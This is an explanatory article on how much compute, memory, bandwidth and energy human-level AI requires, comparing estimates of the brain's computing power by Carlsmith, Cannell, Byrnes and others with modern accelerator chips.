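# What hardware human-level artificial intelligence requires

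## What a computer must supply to think at a human level

Human-level artificial intelligence means a system, made of any material, that does the range of intellectual tasks people do about as well as they do. The hardware question is how much arithmetic and memory such a system needs, how fast data must move between the two, how small the hardware must be, and how much electrical power it needs. The two working examples to reason from are the human brain, which does these tasks with about a litre and a half of tissue, and the silicon processors in data centres, which run today's leading AI models. Engineers and futurists have proposed many other substrates (the physical materials and devices that carry out a computation), including magnetic devices, single molecules, light and superconductors.

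Estimating the hardware needed for human-level AI requires a definition of "human-level". *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines a task as any specified relation between inputs and outputs. Examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and returning code that solves it within an hour, or reading a manuscript sent to *Nature* and returning a review as good as the average referee's within a week. Because tasks have deadlines, hardware estimates are given in operations per second rather than total operations. The definition doesn't require consciousness, personal identity or a body, and where a task needs hands, it counts only the brain's share of the work. *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (James 2020) lists some rougher tests,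 such as earning a university degree, holding down a job, making coffee, and the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation.

### Running, training and copying

Running a finished AI system takes far less hardware than training it, though people often don't distinguish the two. Training means adjusting the system's internal numbers on examples until it performs well. According to Carlsmith, ResNet-152, a program that names the objects in photographs, takes about 10^10 operations to classify one image and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

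Language models have the same gap between training and use, and a rule of thumb gives its approximate size. A model with N weights (adjustable numbers) performs about 2N operations for each token (a word or a piece of one). Training it on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, a formula that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies to the LLaMA family of models. Training therefore takes about as much computation as running the finished model over 3D tokens. LLaMA-3 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to run the model over 45 trillion tokens. One copy producing ten tokens a second would need about 140,000 years to produce that many.

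Training happens once, though, and the trained model is easy to copy. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into large numbers of robots. A new substrate that could only run trained models would therefore still be useful, because silicon could do the training.

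Whole-brain emulation simulates a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The computing power it needs depends on how much biology the simulation has to include. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 arithmetic operations per second for a coarse model of neuron populations to 10^43 for a model of single molecules. Human-level AI is a separate goal, because a system can match people at their tasks without reproducing any particular person. The upper end of the range therefore does not indicate what human-level AI requires, unless molecular detail turns out to matter for the tasks themselves.

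### Units

| Quantity | Unit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | FLOP/s | Floating-point operations per second: additions, multiplications and the like on numbers in a form of scientific notation |
| Memory capacity | bytes (8 bits each) | How much the machine can hold at once |
| Memory bandwidth | bytes per second | How much data can pass between memory and arithmetic units |
| Delay | seconds | The time from sending a signal or request to getting the result |
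| Energy per operation | picojoules (pJ) | 1 pJ is a trillionth of a joule; 1 pJ per operation equals a trillion operations per second per watt |
| Areal density | devices or bits per cm² | How tightly the parts fit on a chip |

The natural unit of work for brains and brain-like chips is the synaptic operation, in which one signal passes through one connection between neurons. The machine equivalent is one multiplication and one addition, which James counts as two floating-point operations.

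No single row of the table is enough to specify the hardware. Carlsmith makes his estimates in FLOP/s on the assumption that the computer has enough of everything else, and he warns that without memory and bandwidth the arithmetic units sit idle. He cites a large brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of all its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory. Izhikevich ran it without that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, which required extra arithmetic.

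### From transistors to neural networks

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. Two transistors in series pass current only if both are on, which is the logical operation AND, and two in parallel pass it if either is on, which is OR. Designers combine these logic gates into circuits that add binary digits, and combine adders into circuits that multiply. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a multiplier for four-bit whole numbers. (CMOS is the silicon transistor technology used in nearly all present chips.) The multiplier needs 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. Good design might reduce this to 300, with perhaps 30 switching in any one operation. Real chips have far more transistors per operation. Nvidia's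 H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI, has about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick, though many of them serve other purposes.

A neural network needs little besides multiplication and addition. Each artificial neuron takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function f, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

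y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each multiplies a vector by a matrix of a million weights, which takes about two million operations. Language models consist mostly of such layers, along with a mechanism called attention, which relates each word to the words before it and is also largely matrix multiplication. In the ordinary dense design, the hardware has to fetch every weight for every token.

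Fetching weights from memory limits speed. The weights of LLaMA-2 70B fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To produce ten tokens a second for one user, a machine must read 1.4 terabytes of weights every second but do only 1.4 trillion operations, while an H100 can do up to 989 trillion. In general, according to a standard formula that Patel and Singh use, the attainable speed is the smaller of P and B × I, where P is peak arithmetic speed, B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations per byte fetched (here, one). Batching, which means serving many requests at once, raises I because the machine reads the weights once for all of them. It helps less with intermediate results, which are stored separately for each conversation. Engineers call this limit on moving data the memory wall. It has been getting worse because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed, according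 to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

Moving data also takes energy, usually more than computing with it. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire, which takes energy ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length. Ho and colleagues take 2 picofarads per centimetre as typical, so at 0.65 volts, sending a bit along a centimetre of wire takes about 0.4 pJ. Switching a logic gate can take as little as 0.0001 pJ, and an entire 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 pJ. As transistors shrink, they take less energy to switch, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire stays about the same, so wires account for a growing share of the total energy.

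Fetching data from outside the chip takes even more energy. *RPU* (2026), which describes a processor for language models, gives a figure of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a recent generation of the stacked memory that sits beside GPUs. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 55 pJ, nearly two hundred times the energy of the multiplication and addition that use it. Figures from 2014 by the engineer Mark Horowitz, which Sze reproduces, show a similar pattern. A 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 pJ, while reading 32 bits takes 5 pJ from a small memory on the chip and 640 pJ from a separate memory chip. The extra energy goes into carrying the bit from the memory cell to the outside, since the cells themselves switch with about as little energy as logic does, as IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015) pointed out.

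### Density, speed and heat

Nearly all the energy a chip uses ends up as heat, and this ties density, speed and energy together:

devices per cm² × switchings per second × energy per switching = watts per cm²

Take the H100 again. Its 80 billion transistors cover about 8 cm², which makes 10^10 per cm². Its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and if a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the average transistor switches 1.83 × 10^8 times a second. At 10^-16 joules per switching, the bottom of the range that Ho and colleagues give for present chips, the result is

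10^10 × 1.83 × 10^8 × 10^-16 ≈ 183 watts per cm².

The H100 is rated at 700 watts, or a little under 90 watts per cm², so the estimate is good to about a factor of two. Fans and cold plates can remove about 100 watts per cm², and water pumped through channels in the silicon has removed several hundred in the laboratory. Ten times the transistors in the same area, at the same speed and energy per switch, would produce over 1,800 watts per cm² by the same estimate. The designer would have to run the transistors more slowly, use less energy per switch or spread them out. Spreading them out adds delay because signals have further to travel, and even light covers only 16 cm in one cycle of the H100's clock.

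A dense, slow machine, built roughly like the brain, would need devices that use almost no power when idle. If switching were the only source of heat, the same heat budget would allow a stack of some 180,000 layers of transistors at a thousand switchings a second. But transistors also leak current when idle. Ho and colleagues use a leakage of 6.5 × 10^-9 watts per transistor, which comes to 65 watts per cm² for each layer at any clock speed. That is probably too high, since they also cite a 2014 finding that leakage made up less than 2 per cent of a processor's energy use. Yet even 2 watts a layer would rule out a stack of a thousand layers.

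Physics also sets a floor under the energy of one particular step, the erasure of a bit. Before erasure a memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state whatever it held before. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least that much, and at absolute temperature T this takes heat of at least

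E = kT ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

at 300 kelvin, a warm room. This is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. The switch in the example above uses about 35,000 times as much. Some of the gap has to stay, because random thermal motion would keep flipping bits behind so low an energy barrier, and Ho and colleagues allow another factor of ten to a hundred for reliability. The limit covers only erasure, so a reversible computer, one that never discards information, could in principle go below it.

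### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec was one of two writers who made the hardware question famous by using it to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so he estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Extrapolating the falling price of computing, he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. Supercomputers would reach it sooner, but he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when people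 were so plentiful.

Kurzweil (2005) gave bolder dates in *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected supercomputers to have enough power by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, the software to be ready by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

The forecasts held up fairly well on arithmetic. In 2020 a V100 GPU did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, by Carlsmith's figure. Moravec also believed that computers kept a constant ratio of about one megabyte to one MIPS, but the V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, some 3,000 times less than that ratio implies. He misjudged the economics too, because AI companies did not wait for cheap machines. The five largest technology companies put more than $400 billion into data centres and similar capital projects in 2025, according to figures cited by Patel and Singh.

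The two men also differed over materials. Kurzweil listed successors to flat silicon: carbon nanotubes (tubes about a nanometre wide), other molecules, DNA, electron spin, light and quantum computers. His main hope was for three-dimensional molecular circuits. Moravec thought molecular and quantum computers would matter eventually, but that humanlike robots would probably arrive without them. Silicon has so far done better than predictions of its end suggested. Two decades after Kurzweil's list, *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (Gasarch, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) still surveys DNA, spintronic, optical and quantum computing as alternatives to ordinary hardware.

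The usual objection to such forecasts is that a powerful computer is useless without the right software. Both forecasters knew this and argued that the software would follow. Machine learning has since partly met this objection, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. The need for training also means that hardware powerful enough to run a human-level system may arrive well before hardware powerful enough to create one.

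### Enough hardware and necessary hardware

An estimate based on the brain can show that some amount of hardware is enough, but not that so much is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one bridge exists to learn from. Counting its bricks might establish that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain is more like a steel bridge, so the estimator must first work out how many bricks could replace a given amount of steel. Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, which likewise does not establish the minimum.

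The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith a reason to take the brain's figures more strictly. He expected that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs them almost as efficiently as possible. If he is right, a machine that had to do everything people do could not need much less than the brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and nobody has identified such a task and proved that it meets both conditions.

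A proposed substrate can't be ruled out just because its connections are less dense than the brain's, since no one has shown that intelligence needs that density. Nor is matching an estimate in FLOP/s enough to qualify it, because the estimate assumes suitable software and adequate memory and bandwidth. The brain does prove that 1.5 litres and, by James's figure, nearly 20 watts are enough for a machine made of neurons to think at a human level.

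## How much computing the human brain does

Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic and the brain's FLOP/s can't be measured directly. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), he groups the evidence under four methods. The first models the brain's mechanisms cell by cell. The others work from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, from the brain's energy supply, and from the rate at which it moves information. The estimates range from 10^12 FLOP/s to more than 10^21.

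### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signals down a longer fibre, the axon. When the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, runs down the axon to the synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of that change is the synapse's strength, which corresponds to a weight in an artificial network.

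The first method assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's tasks only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced the signalling could then leave out the rest of the biology. Carlsmith begins with the number of spikes that reach synapses each second:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15

The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast for a while, but the brain doesn't have the energy to sustain it on average. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated how much energy a spike uses, and from that estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings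 suggest higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Several of Carlsmith's experts still preferred figures of 1 to 10 spikes per second, and the top of that range would raise his upper estimates tenfold.

The simplest model needs one operation per spike at each synapse. Because a spike is all or nothing, the computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying. Carlsmith allows for up to 100 operations, partly to cover a model by Rahul Sarpeshkar in which each spike sets off a 20-millisecond response that takes 40 operations to compute. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, the estimate for the synapses is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

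The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but this step may still need substantial computing because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a spike has arrived. The amount of computing then depends on how elaborate the neuron model is. The simplest model just replaces negative numbers with zero, as artificial networks do. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two short equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real cells. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the flow of ions through the membrane. The model in the table that needs the most computing is a deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained to imitate one cortical neuron.

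| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Negative numbers set to zero | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 every millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^7 every millisecond | about 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are already more than the tasks require and uses them as his upper limit, so his estimate for firing decisions is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

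Carlsmith expects learning to add little. In the usual training method for artificial networks, adjusting the weights takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning would only double the total. Lennie's energy figures fit this, since ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. Some learning methods need more computation, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect many cells at once. These signals are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so modelling them could take little arithmetic even if they are important to thought.

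Evidence from some well-studied circuits supports the simpler models. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations reproduce those rhythms well. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal dodge approaching objects seems to compute logarithms and sums, which a program could do directly. These cases may not be typical, because researchers may have managed to explain only the easy circuits.

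### Dendrites and the highest estimates

The argument for higher estimates is mostly about dendrites. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and the effect of one input can depend on which other inputs arrive nearby at the same time. Simple models leave this out and treat a dendrite as a cable that adds up its inputs.

Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for as many neurons as a brain has. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

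Carlsmith takes this result seriously but doesn't think it settles much. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might work, and they were predicting voltages and spike times with a precision that the brain's tasks may not need. The amount of computing needed to predict a system is also weak evidence of what the system can do. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's other programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching a living one to recognise handwritten digits. If it could learn to do this, single neurons would be far more capable than the simple models imply. Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it could.

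Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, also arrived at 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015, using a different method. He compared a neuron to a small convolutional network, a program that slides the same filters across an image. A spike in a dendrite lets one strong input dominate its neighbours, and convolutional networks have a similar step, called max-pooling. For each neuron, he therefore counted the operations needed to apply filters that covered its dendritic branches over five time steps. The filters measured 3 × 4 × 5 for the small granule cells of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and 10 × 1,000 × 5 for its Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 synapses each. The cerebellum accounts for almost all of his total. He called the figure a lower bound because it left out learning, the chemistry of proteins, and changes in the activity of genes.

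He wrote that most neurons go through the cycle of receiving inputs and firing 50 to 1,000 times a second. According to Lennie's calculation, the brain's energy supply is too small for neurons to fire that often on average. The omitted chemistry is also a weak reason to expect a higher number, because gene activity takes minutes to change and a computer would seldom have to update it.

A toy calculation that Dario Amodei, another adviser, suggested to Carlsmith shows how cheap dendrites might be. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 operations, and applying one non-linear function to the sum takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own non-linear function, and combine the results at the cell body:

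10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, and even one branch per input would increase the computing required only about elevenfold. But this calculation assumes the computer processes every input at every time step. If it instead processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to update 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, the branches could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computing firing decisions require.

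### Scaling up from vision

The second method estimates how much computing a machine needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. This doesn't require knowing what each neuron does. Moravec used the retina, whose work he put at 10^9 calculations per second. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adjusts to different levels of light. Deep networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

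The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina by this ratio gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, and scaling up the estimates based on deep networks gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight because nobody has shown that the retina's job needs networks that large, and he was unsure how much more computing they would need to cover the million cells that send the retina's output to the brain.

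The visual cortex offers another starting point. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes about 10^9 operations per image, and people can recognise around ten images a second. Carlsmith supposes that matching human recognition would take 100 times as much arithmetic. He also supposes that recognition of this kind occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which itself holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons:

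10 × 10^9 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other inputs give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He rightly calls the inputs "very made-up". The exercise still provides a weak check on the first method, because an answer far above 10^17 requires assuming either that recognition uses a tiny fraction of the visual cortex or that the programs fall short of human vision by a huge factor.

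### Energy and communication as limits

The third method starts from the brain's 20 watts. With each erasure costing at least the Landauer limit, the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The limit in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation erases. If each operation erases one bit, the limit is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If it erases eight bits, for 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Today's multiplier circuits erase hundreds of bits per operation, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

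Landauer's principle sets a firm upper limit on the brain's computing only if the brain computes the way a chip does. A reversible machine could in theory do the same work while erasing very few bits. Many of the experts Carlsmith spoke to were still confident that the brain stays well below the limit. Their better arguments were about how much energy biological hardware wastes, and hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

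The fourth method is the least developed. The brain's capacity for moving data may indicate how much it calculates, because a computer needs some balance between the two. Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's communication is no better than a V100 GPU's, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, used a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links through a random network. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link, it estimated that the brain handles 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow in a second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred, and Carlsmith did not vet either of them.

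People put out information slowly, at around ten bits a second in speech and many other activities, but a small output can take a lot of computation to produce. For example, the number RSA-240, set as a factoring challenge, is about 800 bits long, and finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of one processor core running for 900 years.

### The central estimate and its critics

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. He bases this on all four methods but gives most weight to the first. He sees a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgements, and he warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

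In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience's standard methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which suggests that neuroscience is far from a firmer answer about how much computing the brain does.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that Carlsmith's range is too wide because it includes too many poorly informed estimates. He estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, that each is active about once every two seconds, and that each activation does the work of one to ten low-precision operations. That comes to 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

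Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gave a lower estimate in 2023, calling 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He prefers a count of 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the larger number seems to assume that all neurons have as many synapses as one well-connected type in the cortex. He thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 per second than to 1, and that one operation per spike is plenty, since parts of what a dendrite does may amount to a few ANDs and ORs. He would then divide the estimate by perhaps 100, because imitating a machine's parts takes far more computing than doing its job. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a 3-gigahertz computer, though cruder imitations had run the same games acceptably on 25-megahertz machines.

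The analogy works if we already know which details can be left out. The programmers who wrote the crude imitations could check whether the games still played properly, but nobody can yet run that check on a simplified cortex, and Byrnes acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of 100. Cannell also objected that GPUs are badly suited to the way the brain computes. They multiply whole matrices, including the zeros, whereas each neuron connects to few others and seldom fires. On a GPU, he argued, 10^14 synapses could become 10^15 matrix entries that need updating 100 times a second, which is 10^17 FLOP/s. Matching the same brain could therefore take a thousand times as much computation on one kind of hardware as on another.

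### Memory

The brain seems to keep most of what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, estimates the total as

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 59 to 590 terabytes.

The 4.7-bit figure comes from Thomas Bartol and colleagues, who measured how much synapses vary in 2015. It corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. They offered it as a minimum, but other estimates are lower, some as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would hold about 3 terabytes.

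Combined with Olin-Ammentorp's average of 0.7 spikes per second, the same numbers imply a memory bandwidth of 41 to 410 terabytes per second, the rate at which the brain uses its stored synaptic strengths. It can do this because each strength is stored at the synapse where it acts. Cannell calculates that if the strengths were instead stored conventionally, in memory chips three centimetres from the processor, reading all of them once would take almost 3,000 joules, and reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain only has to send neurons' signals over such distances, and it has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses.

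Cannell concludes that a 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding one such network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which together could run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

Byrnes thinks this badly overstates what a human-level system must store. He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about the world. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and he guesses that it contains 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. He later allowed for 100 gigabytes. Even 10 gigabytes would mean storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

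That leaves the brain with thousands of synapses for every few bits of knowledge. Byrnes suggests that one piece of information may need many synapses because it is used in many calculations. Critics replied that the spare capacity may let people learn from so few examples. If they are right, a machine that had to learn as quickly as a person might need close to the full 59 terabytes, while one that only used what it already knew might need far less. No experiment has separated the two cases.

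### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's energy efficiency from the same inputs. With 0.7 spikes per second at each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and 20 watts for the whole brain, he gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 0.3 to 0.03 pJ per operation. The tenfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of synapses. He concedes that treating the release of chemicals at a synapse as a simple multiplication is "undoubtedly reductive". If each event at a synapse is equivalent to ten operations, the brain is ten times as efficient as he estimates.

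Most of the brain's 20 watts goes to things other than computation. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 28 per cent of its energy to hold neurons at their resting voltage, ready to fire. Spikes take 13 per cent, and pumping ions back across the membrane afterwards takes another 13. Using a different breakdown, Levy and Calvert (2021) found that the human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation, which leaves computation less than 3 per cent of the two combined. Brains, like chips, therefore use much of their energy to move signals, and hardware that eliminated only the energy used for computation would barely reduce the total.

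The brain's 20 watts include the power used for learning, since the brain has no separate training phase. Olin-Ammentorp instead counts the whole body's 100 watts, because people learn by moving about and doing things. Over 25 years, that comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights.

### Whether the brain is near the physical limits

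Cannell argues that the brain already works about as efficiently as physics allows, at least for machines that use ordinary wires and discard information as they compute. If so, no such machine could do the same operations with much less energy.

He begins with wires, treating each as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, because an electron at the energies involved is spread over about that distance. He then assumes that passing a bit along each segment takes as much energy as one reliable bit erasure, about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. That is roughly 0.1 pJ per bit for each millimetre, close to what wires on real chips use. The same rule gives about 1 watt for all the brain's axons and dendrites, carrying ten bits a second.

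Cannell estimates the minimum power that synapses need from the noise in their signals. A synapse represents a number by an amount of electric charge, and if N charged particles carry that charge, the total varies randomly by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, requires √N to be about 256, so N is about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At the low voltages found in the brain, the minimum power for all the synapses together is then between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for its size.

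The brain's slowness fits the same account. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second. Chips run about a million times faster than that, but a brain that ran even a thousand times faster would give off 10 kilowatts of heat. Cannell thinks that, for the same power, a slow machine with an enormous memory learns better than a fast one with a small memory. He expects human-level AI to arrive only when progress in conventional chips is nearly over, and he expects the most efficient hardware for it to resemble the brain.

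Several steps in this argument are open to challenge. Moving a bit erases nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it. Byrnes makes this point about axons, which spend energy in proportion to their length while doing no computation that would require it. The usual formula for a wire, ½CV², also gives a different result from Cannell's rule at lower voltages. At 1 volt both give 0.1 pJ per millimetre. At 0.1 volts the rule gives 0.01 pJ, but the formula gives 0.001 pJ because energy falls with the square of the voltage. So the rule describes chip wires at ordinary voltages fairly well, but it doesn't set a minimum for all wires.

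The estimate for synapses depends heavily on the assumed precision of 8 bits. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured, the same calculation gives only about 700 particles, which lowers the minimum almost a hundredfold. Cannell defends the higher figure by arguing that learning seems to need 5 to 8 bits, and that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy even if they are few.

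Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy, as Carlsmith reports. Olin-Ammentorp's figures of 0.03 to 0.3 pJ are at the top of that range, at 10 million to 100 million times the energy needed to erase one bit. Cannell could fairly answer that no device can do a usable multiplication with so little energy as a single erasure takes. But even by his own minimum of 100,000 particles, the brain uses roughly 20 to 200 times more energy than necessary on each synaptic operation, if the full 20 watts is attributed to synapses.

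His argument about size applies more to animals than to machines. He calculates that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,200 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation. Its surface would then give off about 10 watts per square centimetre, while the cold plates on current chips remove around 100.

Byrnes also doubts that energy use matters much in practice. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about two dollars an hour in electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the wage of the person whose work it did. This argument considers only the cost of electricity, so it doesn't apply to a robot that has to carry its own battery.

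### Cheaper ways than the brain's

Even if each synapse is efficient, the figures above don't show that the brain's work requires as many synaptic operations as the brain performs. Cannell's estimate for the wires takes the brain's layout as given, and he treats the layout's efficiency as a separate question with less direct evidence. The brain had to evolve through changes to earlier brains, using cells that grow, feed and repair themselves and instructions short enough to fit in a genome. Carlsmith counts these constraints among the reasons a machine might need less computing than his estimated range.

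In vision, for example, an artificial network can learn one edge detector and apply it all over an image. The brain has no practical way to share synapses like this, so each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn its own detector. Arithmetic is a more extreme case, and Cannell agrees that the brain is inefficient at it. If a person takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, the brain carries out at least 4 × 10^15 synaptic operations in that time by Olin-Ammentorp's figures, while a chip needs one multiplication. Planning an experiment or reviewing a manuscript falls somewhere between arithmetic and the tasks, if any, that the brain already does with as little computation as possible, but nobody knows where.

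## The silicon processors that run today's AI models

The leading AI models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. As of late 2026, the newest include Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Google's two eighth-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. The figures below come from Nvidia and from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). The arithmetic speeds are for 4-bit numbers.

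| Chip | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 × 10^15 | 288 gigabytes | 19.2 terabytes per second |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 × 10^15 | 216 gigabytes | 6.5 terabytes per second |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 × 10^15 | 288 gigabytes | 8.6 terabytes per second |

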